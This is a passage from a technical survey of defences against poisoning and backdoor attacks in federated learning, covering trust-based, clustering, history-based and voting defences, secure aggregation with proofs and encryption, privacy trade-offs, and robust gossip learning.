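The first malicious client gets no weight. The second client's update makes an angle of just under 90° with the reference, so the server shrinks it from a length of 100 to 2 and gives it a sixth of the total weight. The weighted average is (1.28, −0.32), compared with (1.43, 0) from the honest clients alone and (1.25, −13.75) under plain averaging. Malicious clients can push the model sideways but cannot reverse it relative to the reference, because every update with nonzero weight makes an acute angle with Δ₀, and so does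 their average.

Cao and colleagues also proved that the final model stays within a bounded distance of the best one for any number of malicious clients. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, one training step per round, and client and server data drawn from the same distribution. The bound for each round is loose. Even with a perfect reference, it allows the aggregated update to differ from the true gradient by twice the gradient's length, as much as an exactly reversed update would.

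### How FLTrust performed and what the clean data must look like

Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on six datasets, with 20% of clients malicious and every client taking one training step per round. On CIFAR-10 without an attack, plain averaging misclassified 16% of test images and FLTrust 18%. The most damaging untargeted attack raised FLTrust's error to 20%, the trimmed mean's to 72% and the median's to 82%. Backdoors planted with scaled updates succeeded against FLTrust at most 3% of the time on any dataset. Because the server does not rely on a majority, FLTrust also kept its accuracy with 40–60% of clients malicious, depending on the dataset.

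FLTrust still depends on the clients' updates for its accuracy. On unevenly divided MNIST digits, a model trained on the root dataset alone had an error of 21%, compared with 5% for FLTrust. Each step of the rule also helps protect against attacks. When the server kept negative cosines, attacks raised the error to 90% or more, and when it skipped the rescaling, the scaled backdoor attack raised the error to 94%.

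An unrepresentative root dataset can undo FLTrust's protection. Cao and colleagues drew increasing shares of the dataset's 100 examples from a single class, which would make up 10% of a balanced sample. The table gives test errors without an attack and under an attack designed for FLTrust.

| Share from one class | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, attack | Fashion-MNIST, no attack | Fashion-MNIST, attack | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attack |
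|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 6% | 11% | 14% | 18% | 20% |
| 40% | 6% | 8% | 12% | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| 60% | 8% | 13% | 15% | 90% | 21% | 68% |
| 80% | 11% | 90% | 16% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

When the root dataset's bias is 60%, the model still appears to work well if nobody attacks it, so an operator might not notice that the root dataset is inadequate. Mouri and colleagues confirmed on the purchase data that a more biased root dataset lowers accuracy and makes attacks more damaging. They kept the bias at 10% when they tested FLTrust against XFED, their attack in which malicious clients do not coordinate. FLTrust withstood the attack, but those results show it at close to its best.

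FLTrust's trust scores only weakly distinguish malicious clients from honest ones. In *Federated Art Chase* (2026), ten clients fine-tuned a model, and the honest clients' average score was only 0.384 without an attack. All ten clients had a positive score in every round of every run, so FLTrust limited malicious clients' influence but never excluded any of them. With half the clients malicious, one attack's success rate rose from 3.0% in round 40 to 4.0% in round 50.

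Label flipping is hard to detect from the direction of the updates, since they come from real training and agree with one another. *FoggyTrust* (2026) divides clients into groups of ten and computes trust scores within each group. This helped against model poisoning but not against label flipping on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. A few inaccurate scores matter more in a group of ten clients than in a group of 100.

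### Attackers who aim at the reference

Cao and colleagues built their adaptive attack by putting FLTrust's formula into the optimisation framework of Fang and colleagues. The attacker knows the reference update and every honest update. Each malicious client starts from the trimmed-mean attack and improves its update by trying random changes to its direction.

With a balanced root dataset, this attack did the same damage as the trimmed-mean attack it started from, to two decimal places, on all six datasets. The search tried only 100 random directions for each malicious client, very few for a network with many thousands of weights. This is therefore weak evidence that FLTrust withstands an informed attacker, and Cao and colleagues acknowledged that stronger attacks might exist.

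Guo and colleagues later found attacks that weaken FLTrust. Their attack on a small subnetwork trains longer on the malicious clients' data, which makes the update less opposed to FLTrust's reference update. When Fashion-MNIST was divided evenly among 50 clients and 20% of them were malicious, FLTrust's error was 11% under the standard trimmed-mean attack and 58% under the modified version. With 10% malicious, the most damaging modified attack raised the error to only 14%.

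### Malicious clients that resemble one another

An operator without clean data has to look for patterns in the clients' updates. FoolsGold, which Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh proposed in 2018, targets an attacker who creates many fake clients that share one goal. The server adds up each client's updates so far and compares these totals in pairs. Clients whose totals point in nearly the same direction lose most or all of their weight. The method does not require an honest majority.

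The defence assumes that honest clients' updates differ from one another more than malicious ones do. If all clients hold similar data, the honest updates also resemble one another, and the defence reduces their weight. A lone malicious client keeps its full weight because no other client sends a similar update. Two malicious clients can also hide their cooperation by sending Δ + z and Δ − z, where z is orthogonal to Δ and has the same length. The cosine similarity between these updates is 0, but they add up to 2Δ.

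DeepSight (Rieger, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) estimates what kind of data produced an update. Each class has its own group of weights in a classifier's last layer, and training on a class changes that group most. A client that trains mainly on backdoor examples therefore tends to change few groups. The server also compares the submitted models' predictions on random inputs. It then clusters the updates, drops clusters in which most members look suspicious, and limits the length of the remaining updates. An attacker can make its data appear more varied by mixing in more ordinary examples. The server is also likely to misjudge some honest clients, because those that hold only a few classes can look malicious, as Zawad and colleagues found.

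### An honest majority that clusters together

Other defences look for the largest group of similar updates and assume that they come from honest clients. SignGuard (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) calculates the shares of positive, negative and zero entries in each update. It clusters clients by these shares, discards updates with unusual norms and averages the remaining updates in the largest cluster.

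Sign counts can expose the attack from *A Little Is Enough*. Late in training, the honest averages are small compared with the spread that the attacker subtracts from them, so nearly all the malicious entries are negative, compared with about half of an honest client's. The counts don't reveal attacks with balanced signs, such as PoisonedFL. With SignGuard as the defense, XFED lowered accuracy on the purchase data by 22 points.

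FLAME (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2022) targets backdoors in three stages:

1. The server clusters updates by the angles between them and keeps a cluster only if it contains more than half of the clients.
2. It shortens the remaining updates to the median length of all updates in the round.
3. It averages them and adds random noise in proportion to that length, to disrupt any backdoor that remains.

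The first two stages are meant to reduce the noise needed in the third, which would otherwise lower accuracy.

FLAME fails when a malicious update points almost the same way as the honest ones. Earlier tests showed this with updates that changed only the layers essential to a backdoor. *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning* (2024) reports that an optimised attack achieved very high backdoor success against FLAME, while main-task accuracy stayed close to that of training without an attack. The attack worked better when clients' data differed, because honest models then varied more and hid the malicious ones.

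Untargeted attacks can also get through. In Guo and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, with six of the 30 clients malicious, FLAME's error was 49% without an attack and 50–52% under four standard attacks. Subnetwork versions of the same attacks raised it to 54–87%. Because the models were poor even without an attack, these tests are better evidence that the weakness exists than of how large it would be in a well-trained system.

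### Two ways of finding the honest group in 2026

*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses two weaknesses of clustering, which discards unusual honest clients and fails when malicious clients outnumber honest ones in a round. The method requires at least two clients known to be honest. The server reduces every update to its position along the two directions in which updates vary most, and uses the distance between two trusted clients' updates to decide how close neighbours must be to form a cluster.

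A small neural network then generates artificial points around the edge of the honest cluster. The server clusters again, and the artificial points can connect isolated honest updates to that cluster. Zhang, Yang and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and news recommendation, including when many clients are malicious.

Their attackers can switch between honest and malicious behaviour but do not know the aggregation rule. An attacker that knew the rule could keep its deviation out of the two directions that the server examines, much as a small deviation can evade Divide-and-Conquer. It could also place updates where the artificial points would connect them to the honest group.

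CRAFT, the method that Shome and Eiers built on the distortion caused by compression, looks for the honest group in different measurements. The server puts every update on a common scale, then compresses and decompresses it. It records five numbers: two measures of the error, the change in direction, the change in the share of near-zero entries, and how much smaller the update became. It finds the smallest ball in this five-dimensional space that contains more than half the clients, and gives each client the weight

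1 / (1 + (2d)⁴)

where d is the client's distance from the centre of the ball, divided by its radius. A client halfway to the edge gets a weight of 0.5, one at the edge 0.06 and one at twice the radius 0.004. The server then takes a weighted median of the updates for each model weight.

With nine of 25 clients malicious and the data evenly divided, CRAFT had the best accuracy in seven of 18 combinations of dataset and attack, and was within 1.7 points of the best in the others. Divide-and-Conquer was best in eight, but its server has to estimate the number of malicious clients. CRAFT did without this estimate and was more consistent.

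Shome and Eiers also tested CRAFT against an attacker who knew how it worked. The attacker reversed the honest average, as in inner product manipulation, and simulated the whole defence to find the most damaging size for its update. This changed accuracy little on CIFAR-10 and the purchase data but lowered it more on Fashion-MNIST. The attacker could vary only the size of its update, so the test did not search for one that gives the same five numbers as an honest update. CRAFT would give such an update full weight.

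Uneven data weakened the signal, as Shome and Eiers expected. As clients' data became less alike, malicious clients' share of the weight under the Min-Max attack rose from 0.28% to 1.21%, still far below the 36% they would have under plain averaging.

### Comparing a client with its own past

FLDetector (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2022) uses the fact that an honest client trains on the same data every time. The server can therefore predict its next update from the last one and the change in the global model:

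predicted Δᵢ = previous Δᵢ − H(wₜ − wₜ₋₁)

H is an estimate of how quickly updates change as the model moves. Suppose a client last sent 0.5 for a single weight, the model has since moved by 0.1, and H is 2. The server predicts that the client's next update will be 0.3. An update of 0.32 is close to this, while −0.7 is suspicious. The server averages each client's prediction errors over several rounds, and if the clients fall into distinct groups, it removes the group with the larger errors.

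Like client momentum, FLDetector needs the same clients to take part in multiple rounds. It also assumes that malicious updates are inconsistent over time. In tests by Xie, Fang and Gong, who designed PoisonedFL, it tended to detect either all the malicious clients or none. On MNIST, the global model's error with FLDetector was 4.72% without an attack and the same under four of seven older attacks, but above 95% under Min-Max and Min-Sum.

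PoisonedFL is designed to keep the signs of fake clients' updates consistent across rounds. Xie, Fang and Gong tried to detect the fake clients by looking for this repetition, but the attacker evaded the check by flipping a small random fraction of the signs in each round, which barely weakened the attack.

### Voting among separately trained models

*Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021) presents a defense that doesn't require identifying the malicious clients. The server trains many global models, each on a different random set of k clients, and predicts by majority vote among them. A malicious client can affect only the models trained on a set that includes it.

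Suppose m of all N clients are malicious. The share of possible sets that include none of them is C(N − m, k)/C(N, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. At worst, the attacker moves every other model from the winning label to the runner-up, which closes the gap by twice their share. The prediction therefore cannot change if

p₁ − p₂ > 2 · (1 − C(N − m, k)/C(N, k))

where p₁ and p₂ are the vote shares of the winner and the runner-up. With 1,000 clients in sets of ten, ten malicious clients can affect 9.6% of the models, so a lead of about 19 points is safe. With 50 malicious clients, the lead has to exceed 81 points. With 67, more than half of the models may be corrupt, and even a unanimous vote has no guarantee.

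The guarantee covers every attack, including one by a client that knows the whole procedure, but it requires training many models, each on few clients' data. With ten organisations, training one model on each set of three would take 120 models, and the guarantee would not hold if two organisations were malicious. Practical versions train only a sample of the possible models or divide the clients into separate groups, as the later FLCert can.

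### PoisonedFL against four kinds of defence

Xie, Fang and Gong tested PoisonedFL against defences based on trusted data, clustering, detection over time, and voting. They added 240 fake clients to 1,200 honest ones, and 10% of clients took part in each round. The attacker did not know which defence it faced. The table gives test errors without and with the attack.

| Defence | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | Purchase | CIFAR-10 |
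|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | 3% → 89% | 17% → 88% | 21% → 67% | 35% → 89% |
| FLAME | 3% → 89% | 16% → 72% | 12% → 28% | 38% → 80% |
| FLDetector | 5% → 90% | 21% → 90% | 17% → 99% | 34% → 90% |
| FLCert | 3% → 88% | 17% → 72% | 18% → 44% | 38% → 90% |

FLTrust probably fails because a random direction is almost at right angles to the reference. In about half the rounds the cosine is slightly positive, so the malicious clients get a little weight, and the effects of their updates accumulate. FLCert's failure is consistent with its guarantee, because one client in six was fake, a larger share than voting can usually certify.

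These results may not carry over to other settings. In Shome and Eiers' tests, with 25 clients and evenly divided data, Krum was the best defence against PoisonedFL on CIFAR-10, and the model reached 57% accuracy. In Xie, Fang and Gong's tests on the same dataset, PoisonedFL reduced the accuracy of a model trained with the closely related Multi-Krum to the level of random guessing.

### Repairing a model after detection

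Removing a malicious client does not remove what it has already done to the model. Retraining from the beginning without it would work, but every remaining client would have to repeat its computation. FedRecover (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2023) lets the server do most of this work. During the original training, the server stores every global model and every client's updates. It then repeats the rounds without the malicious clients and estimates what each remaining client would have sent:

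estimated Δᵢ = stored Δᵢ − H(ŵₜ − wₜ)

Here wₜ is the original model in that round and ŵₜ is the recovered one. FLDetector uses the same kind of correction. Because the errors build up, the server asks the clients for exact updates in the first rounds, at intervals afterwards and at the end.

FedRecover needs considerable storage, 800 gigabytes for 100 clients, a million four-byte weights and 2,000 rounds. It also depends on correct detection, since any malicious client the server misses still contributes to the recovered model.

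### What the server must already have

| Defence | What the server needs |
|---|---|
| FLTrust | Clean examples that represent the clients' data |
| FoolsGold | Each client's past updates, and honest clients whose data differ |
| DeepSight | Honest clients that each hold varied data |
| SignGuard, FLAME, CRAFT | A majority of honest clients with similar updates |
| EnCAgg | The identity of at least two honest clients |
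| FLDetector | Updates from the same clients over many rounds |
| Voting ensembles | Enough computing for many models, and few malicious clients |
| FedRecover | All past updates, and a correct list of malicious clients |

Deployments differ in which of these requirements they can easily meet. A keyboard company can pay people to type clean examples, but a group of hospitals may have no neutral party allowed to hold patient records. Because the hospitals know one another and take part in every round, they can more easily name trusted members or keep a history for each one.

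When the clients are phones, an honest majority is less certain than it looks. Xie, Fang and Gong point out that an attacker can simulate many Android phones on a laptop, so the operator also needs a way to keep fake devices out.

All of these defences except the voting ensembles also require the server to see each client's update, which secure aggregation prevents.

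## Secure aggregation and the checking of hidden updates

Clients hide their updates from the server because an update can reveal the data that produced it. *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (Gilbert, 2022) describes research that reconstructed training examples from gradients alone. In *Lancelot*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2024) ran two such attacks on 100 CIFAR-10 photographs using a small network, and recovered recognisable pictures from unprotected gradients. Secure aggregation prevents this by showing the server only the sum of the updates, which also hides a malicious update among the honest ones.

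### How masks cancel

In the usual protocol, every pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, for each weight. One client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it. Suppose three clients have updates of 2, 5 and 3 for one weight. Clients 1 and 2 share the mask 7, clients 1 and 3 share 4, and clients 2 and 3 share 1.

| Client | Update | Masks | Value sent |
|---|---|---|---|
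| 1 | 2 | +7 + 4 | 13 |
| 2 | 5 | −7 + 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 3 | −4 − 1 | −2 |
| Sum | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Real protocols use whole numbers that wrap around at a large limit q and draw masks uniformly at random from the whole range, so a single masked value gives no information about the update. Clients generate the masks from short shared keys, so they do not have to send each other a number for every weight.

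Phones often lose their connection partway through. If client 3 drops out before sending its value, the server receives 13 and −1, which add up to 12, although the two updates add up to 7. The server needs client 3's keys to remove the leftover masks, 4 and 1. Each client therefore splits its keys into shares at the start and distributes them to the other clients, so that enough of the remaining clients can rebuild the keys.

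If client 3's masked value of −2 then arrives late, the server could add back the pairwise masks, 4 and 1, and learn the update. Clients therefore also add a personal mask. For each client, the others help the server remove either the pairwise masks or the personal one, but never both.

The protocol still requires some trust in the server. Gilbert points out that a dishonest server could invent clients. If clients 2 and 3 were fakes, the server would know the masks 7 and 4 and could work out client 1's update from the value 13.

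### What the server can no longer check

The server can recover only the sum of the updates, 10, from the masked values 13, −1 and −2. The median of the updates is 3, but the median of the masked values is −1. Masking also makes the distances that Krum uses meaningless, along with the angles and clusters that other defences use. RFA can approximate the geometric median through secure sums, but only if clients calculate their own weights honestly.

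A malicious client can therefore submit whatever vector gives the sum it wants, and the masked vector looks as random as any other. *Meta Federated Learning* (Aramoon, Chen and colleagues, 2021) calls this freedom "submission with no consequences".

The client can also cheat on the masks. If it adds one mask to its update and gives the other clients keys for a different one, the masks no longer cancel, and the error enters the global model. Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) note in *RoFL* that the original secure aggregation protocol guarantees privacy but not a correct sum when clients are malicious.

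In principle, clients and server could run any aggregation rule through general secure computation, which lets several parties compute a result without revealing their inputs. Lycklama and colleagues consider this too inefficient for federated learning, so researchers have looked for more efficient checks.

### Proving that an update is small

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In RoFL, each client uses one to prove that the norm of its hidden update is below a limit. For each weight w with mask r, the client sends two numbers:

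gʷhʳ and gʳ

Here g and h are public elements of a mathematical group in which nobody can feasibly work out the exponents. The client cannot later claim to have sent a different w. When the server multiplies the first numbers from all clients, the exponents add up, which gives it the masked sum of the updates. Multiplying the second numbers lets it check that the masks add up to the total it has recovered. If they do not, the server abandons the round and starts again with other clients.

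To limit each weight separately, the client proves that every weight w lies within a fixed range. To limit the Euclidean norm, it also proves that the squares of the weights add up to no more than a set limit. RoFL requires the range proofs for the norm limit too, because the sum of squares wraps around modulo q. With q = 101, an update of (10, 1) has a squared length of 100 + 1 = 101, which wraps around to 0 and would pass any limit.

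The server also has to choose a limit on the length of updates without seeing them. Lycklama and colleagues suggest that clients report the length of their updates and that the server set the limit at 1.5 times the median. A minority of malicious clients cannot move the median far, and the reports reveal little about anyone's data.

The table gives the seconds per round with 48 clients, all running on cloud servers. Lycklama and colleagues extrapolated the times for the full proofs on the two largest models.

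| Task | Weights | Secure aggregation only | Proof of Euclidean norm | Proof for every weight | Proof for a random sample of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 19,000 | 2 | 131 | 122 | 20 |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 62,000 | 2 | 280 | 251 | 38 |
| CIFAR-10, larger network | 273,000 | 21 | 2,250 | 2,216 | 131 |
| Shakespeare text | 818,000 | 881 | 5,623 | 5,386 | 1,114 |

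The last column uses a shortcut in which the server waits until a client has committed to its update, then asks for proofs on a random sample of weights. If at least 0.5% of the weights break the limit, a sample of about 3,700 misses all of them only once in 100 million attempts. The shortcut is weaker against an attacker who changes very few weights. If ten of 273,000 weights are over the limit, the same sample misses all ten about 87% of the time. The shortcut also cannot protect the Euclidean limit, because one oversized weight is enough to make the sum of squares wrap around.

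Bandwidth may be a bigger obstacle than computing time. With 262,000 weights, each client sends 75 megabytes for the Euclidean proof, 72 times as much as without any protection. The amount grows in proportion to the model's size, so with five million weights, a plausible size for a production model, each client would send about 1.4 gigabytes per round, which is a lot for a phone. Compressing the updates cut the time for the larger CIFAR-10 network from 2,250 seconds to 208, but accuracy fell from 85% to 82%.

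### Continuing when a client cheats

In RoFL, a client that cheats on its masks can spoil a training round, even if the server notices. Later systems try to finish the round without the cheater. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) compares several of them. In the table, d is the number of weights, n is the number of clients, and a round is an exchange of messages within a single round of training.

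| System | Message rounds | Client's work grows with | Completes the sum despite cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoFL | 6 | d log n | No |
| ACORN, detecting version | 7 | d log n | No |
| EIFFeL | 4 | dn² | Yes |
| ACORN, robust version | 6 + log n | d log n + log² n | Yes |
| Armadillo | 3 | d + size of a helper committee | Yes |

EIFFeL can check any property of an update, not just its norm, but each client's work quadruples when the number of clients doubles. The ACORN protocol needs far less computation, which Bell, Gascón and colleagues (2023) report as under 80 seconds per client for updates with 250,000 entries. However, the robust version of ACORN needs 9 to 13 message rounds with 1,000 clients, and the server has to wait for slow phones in each round.

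Armadillo reduces the waiting by applying secure aggregation to short keys instead of whole updates. Suppose clients hide the updates 2, 5 and 3 by adding the keys 20, 30 and 40. The server adds the hidden values 22, 35 and 43 to get 100. A small committee of clients helps it find the sum of the keys, 90, which it subtracts to get the sum of the updates, 10. In the real system, each client encrypts its whole update with a much shorter key, so adding up the keys takes little work. Clients prove that they used the same key in both steps and that their update is within the limit.

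Ma and colleagues report that their protocol runs up to 8.9 times as fast as ACORN's robust version, although each client computes about 1.6 times as much. They tested it with at most 5% of clients malicious and 5% dropping out. They assume that the server follows the protocol, though it may try to learn clients' data.

All these proofs allow attacks that stay within the norm limit, including small deviations repeated every round and backdoors on rare inputs. In RoFL's tests, one malicious client that took part in every round brought a rare-input backdoor to 50% success after 75 rounds on handwritten digits and 500 on CIFAR-10. Clients could in principle prove more complicated properties, but a client cannot prove that its update is close to the others because it does not know what the others sent.

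### Splitting updates between servers

With two servers, clients can avoid masks. Each client splits its update into two random-looking numbers and sends one to each server. Client 1 might split 2 into 9 and −7, client 2 might split 5 into −3 and 8, and client 3 might split 3 into 12 and −9. The servers' totals are 18 and −8, which add up to 10, the sum of the three updates. Neither server learns an individual update unless they share what they received.

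The servers can also exchange messages to compute other functions of the split values, including norms and comparisons between clients, much more efficiently than if all the clients did so. LSFL, for example, uses two servers to aggregate with a median-based rule. This approach requires extra communication and the stronger trust assumption that the servers do not collude.

That assumption is hard to meet in practice. Ma and colleagues argue that one company can rarely convincingly isolate its own servers from one another, while outside servers add engineering work and operational risk. Companies using federated learning told Lycklama and colleagues that they had struggled to deploy such an arrangement, even with a non-profit running the other server.

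A dishonest server can also weaken the checks on clients. Su, Bangalore and colleagues point out in *SCIF* that several multi-server systems, including Prio, mainly guarantee privacy, not the validity of clients' inputs, when a server is dishonest.

### Running robust rules on encrypted updates

Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Sorting encrypted numbers is very slow, however, and Krum and similar rules have to rank updates. Lancelot gives this step to a trusted key centre:

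1. Clients encrypt their models and send them to the server.
2. The server calculates the distances between the models in encrypted form and sends them to the key centre.
3. The key centre decrypts and sorts the distances, then returns an encrypted list with a 1 for each selected client and a 0 for each of the others.
4. The server multiplies each encrypted model by its 1 or 0 and adds up the results.
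5. The key centre decrypts the combined model and sends it to the clients.

With updates of 2, 5 and 3 and the list 1, 0, 1, the server would obtain an encrypted 5, the sum of 2 and 3, without learning that it had dropped client 2. Jiang and colleagues tested Krum, Multi-Krum and a rule they call the median, which selects clients by distance instead of sorting the values of each weight. They ran their own system on powerful graphics processors. The table gives the time per training epoch.

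| Rule and clients | Weights | No encryption | Standard encryption library | Lancelot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum, 10 | 62,000 | 1.2 seconds | 58 seconds | 3.7 seconds |
| Krum, 10 | 21 million | 30 seconds | 3.2 hours | 9 minutes |
| Multi-Krum, 50 | 62,000 | 10 seconds | 25 minutes | 63 seconds |
| Multi-Krum, 50 | 21 million | 41 seconds | 93 hours | 3.9 hours |
| Median by distance, 100 | 62,000 | 20 seconds | 82 minutes | 3.2 minutes |
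| Median by distance, 100 | 21 million | 81 seconds | 265 hours | 12.4 hours |

If each epoch is one round, 200 rounds would take about 30 hours with ten clients and more than three months with 100, so the method suits a federation of ten hospitals much better than a federation of many phones.

The key centre learns the distance between every pair of clients' models and could decrypt any individual model it obtained, although Jiang and colleagues claim that no information leaks. Krum also has a privacy problem that encryption cannot solve, because it selects a single client's model, which every client then receives as the new global model. Multi-Krum exposes less because it averages several models. Encryption makes neither rule more robust, so attacks designed for them still work.

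*SRFed* (Lu, 2026) avoids the trusted centre by using functional encryption, which lets the server learn one chosen function of an encrypted value and nothing else. The clients jointly create the keys. For each layer of each client's model, the server learns a single number, the projection onto the same layer of the global model. It then clusters clients by these numbers and discards the cluster whose members are least similar in direction.

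Training on MNIST with 20 clients for 100 rounds took 28.7 hours, compared with 67.7 hours for ShieldFL, an earlier system based on homomorphic encryption. When half the clients flipped labels and the data was very uneven, the model still recognised about 70% of the digits under attack, while the other methods Lu tested recognised almost none.

Lu tested only label flipping and random noise. An informed attacker has an obvious way around the projection. If a layer of the global model is (1, 0), the local layers (3, 4) and (3, −4) both have a projection of 3. In a layer of 10,000 weights, an attacker can therefore change the weights along 9,999 independent directions without changing what the server sees. The rule also always discards one cluster, so it excludes honest clients even when nobody attacks.

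### Secure sums over small groups

Aramoon and colleagues proposed a simpler compromise, in which the server divides the selected clients into groups, runs secure aggregation within each group, and applies a robust rule to the group sums. This needs no new cryptography. As with bucketing, the inputs to the rule become more alike, but one malicious client can corrupt its whole group's sum.

If clients join groups at random, the expected share of corrupted groups is

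1 − (1 − f/n)ᶜ

where c is the group size and f/n the malicious share of clients. With 10% of clients malicious, 41% of groups of five are corrupted, and 65% of groups of ten. To keep the expected share below half, at most 12.9% of clients can be malicious with groups of five, 6.7% with groups of ten and 0.7% with groups of 100. Larger groups protect privacy better but tolerate fewer attackers.

Aramoon and colleagues tested six defences on photographs of house numbers and traffic signs, with a white square as the backdoor trigger. All six resisted backdoors better when applied to groups, and Krum improved the most. Norm-bounding, noise and RFA still failed against model replacement.

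The comparison favoured groups because it kept the number of corrupted inputs the same. Three malicious clients are 20% of 15 clients, but only 4% of the 75 clients in 15 groups of five. With an equal share of malicious clients, the attacker would have corrupted many more groups, so the experiments do not show that grouping helps against an attacker who controls a fixed share of all clients.

### Privacy noise, robustness and accuracy

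Secure aggregation hides individual updates, but the sum and the finished model can still reveal something about a client's data, so clients may also add differential privacy noise. If clients do not trust the server, each has to add enough noise to protect its own update, and that noise also makes malicious updates harder to detect.

Suppose 100 clients, ten of them malicious, train a model with a million weights. Each honest update has a length of 1 before the client adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every weight. The noise in one update has a length of about 0.01 × √1,000,000 = 10, and averaging the 90 honest updates reduces it to about 1. A robust rule can leave a larger error, because its squared error can reach κ times the variance of the honest updates, and κ cannot be below 0.125 here. The noise alone contributes a variance of 100, so even the best possible guarantee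 allows an error of √12.5 ≈ 3.5, several times the length of the update the server wants to recover.

Secure aggregation would allow each client to add much less noise, because the server sees only the sum of the updates. If each of 100 clients adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, the noise in the sum still has a standard deviation of √100 × 0.001 = 0.01. But the server then cannot compare the updates, so the operator has to choose between more noise, a weaker defence against malicious clients and weaker privacy.

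Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) proved in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* that some error is unavoidable when an algorithm must keep each honest client's data differentially private from everyone else, including the server, and also tolerate a given share of malicious clients. This minimum error exists even for the simpler task of estimating an average, and the same limit carries over to training. A better aggregation rule can therefore remove only the error above this minimum. The researchers also designed an algorithm whose error nearly matches the minimum.

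### What operators have deployed

Google has published the most detail about a deployed system. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reported more than twenty deployed keyboard models with differential privacy guarantees. Only two also used secure aggregation, so for most of them cryptography did not prevent the server from examining individual updates.

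Differential privacy requires a limit on update length, which also serves as a norm bound, but under secure aggregation a compromised phone can ignore the limit unless the server requires proof that its update is within it. Five of ACORN's seven authors worked at Google, but that is not evidence that Google uses such proofs in Gboard.

Daly and colleagues proposed basing future systems on trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that run a known program and keep its data hidden even from the machine's operator. A server using such an environment could apply Krum or clustering to individual updates at ordinary computing speeds without revealing them to anyone. Clients would have to trust the hardware maker instead of a key centre or a pair of servers, and an attacker who can defeat the aggregation rule would still succeed.

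## Learning without a server or without synchronised rounds

A robust aggregation rule normally runs on one server, which waits for a round's updates and compares them. Some federations have no server, because the clients do not want to trust a single operator or because devices such as sensors can reach only nearby devices. Others have a server that does not wait for slow clients. In both cases, the server or client judging an update has fewer others to compare it with.

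### Averaging with neighbours

In decentralised (peer-to-peer) learning, every client keeps its own model. In each round, client i trains its model, sends the result wᵢ to its neighbours in a network, and then averages what it holds with what it receives:

wᵢ ← sum over j of aᵢⱼwⱼ

aᵢⱼ is the share that client i gives to client j's model. The shares add up to 1, and clients that are not neighbours get none. Suppose four clients in a ring hold the values 0, 4, 8 and 4 for one weight, and each takes the plain average of its own value and its two neighbours' values. The new values are 2.67, 4, 5.33 and 4. Their average is still 4, but they are now much closer together, and more rounds would bring them all to 4. This procedure is called gossip averaging.

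A malicious client in such a network can send a different model to each neighbour. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* (He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2022) points out that the malicious fraction of all clients matters little. One malicious client can influence everyone if it is linked to all the others and they give its model a large share of their averages, while many malicious clients with small shares may achieve almost nothing. The paper instead measures the attacker's strength by δ, the largest total share that any honest client gives to malicious neighbours.

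Attackers can also form a majority among one client's neighbours. Suppose four of 20 clients are malicious. If each client has three randomly chosen neighbours, about one honest client in ten will have a malicious majority among them, but this can't happen if each client has ten neighbours. A client can't tell whether most of its neighbours are malicious, because it sees only their models. This is a problem for rules such as the trimmed mean and Krum, which need an estimate of the number of malicious updates.

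### Why sparse networks tolerate fewer attackers

The honest clients must at least remain connected when the malicious ones are removed from the network. Otherwise, two groups of honest clients can communicate only through the attacker, who can tell each group anything. Earlier methods based on the trimmed mean require much stronger conditions, including dense links between honest clients and an honest majority among each one's neighbours.

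Even a connected network can be too sparse. He and colleagues prove this with two groups of clients, A and B. Everyone within a group has a link to everyone else in it, but only one honest link joins the groups. A single malicious client also has one link to each group. Every client in A holds the value 0, and there are two possibilities:

- Every client in B also holds 0, but the malicious client pretends to be the gateway to a group whose members all hold 1. The honest average is 0.
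- Every client in B holds 1, and the malicious client pretends to represent a group that holds 0. The honest average is 0.5.

Group A sees one link to a group with 0 and one to a group with 1 in both cases, so its answer must be wrong by at least 0.25 in one of them. With 50 clients in each group, the attacker needs only two of about 2,450 links. If the same 101 clients all reported to one server, a single malicious client could hardly affect the result of a robust rule.

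He and colleagues measure connectivity by the spectral gap γ of the honest part of the network, which measures how quickly gossip averaging brings the honest clients' models into agreement. γ is 1 if every honest client has a direct link to every other and 0 if the honest clients are split into disconnected groups. In the ring example, each round removes two-thirds of the distance between every client's model and the average, so γ is 2/3.

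### ClippedGossip

Their defence, ClippedGossip, works like centred clipping, but each client uses its own model as the reference point:

wᵢ ← sum over j of aᵢⱼ(wᵢ + clip(wⱼ − wᵢ, τᵢ))

Here τᵢ is client i's clipping radius. Suppose a client holds 1.0, its honest neighbours send 1.2 and 0.9, and a malicious one sends −100. If all four values have equal weight, plain averaging gives −24.2. With τᵢ = 0.3, the clipped differences from the client's own value are 0.2, −0.1 and −0.3, and the client moves only to 0.95.

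With a suitable τᵢ, one step multiplies the honest clients' typical distance from their average by at most

1 − γ + c√δ

where c is a constant. The proof guarantees that they move closer together only if δ is below γ²/c², so halving γ cuts the tolerable attacker share to a quarter. When clients also use momentum and δ is small enough, the squared length of the honest average gradient falls to the order of δG²/γ², where G² bounds how much honest clients' gradients differ. With γ = 1 this matches the order of error with a server.

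Adding a few links can help considerably. In one network of two groups, a single random link between the groups raised γ from 0.0154 to 0.0286, which would let the network tolerate an attacker share about 3.4 times as large. For this reason, He and colleagues recommend adding random links.

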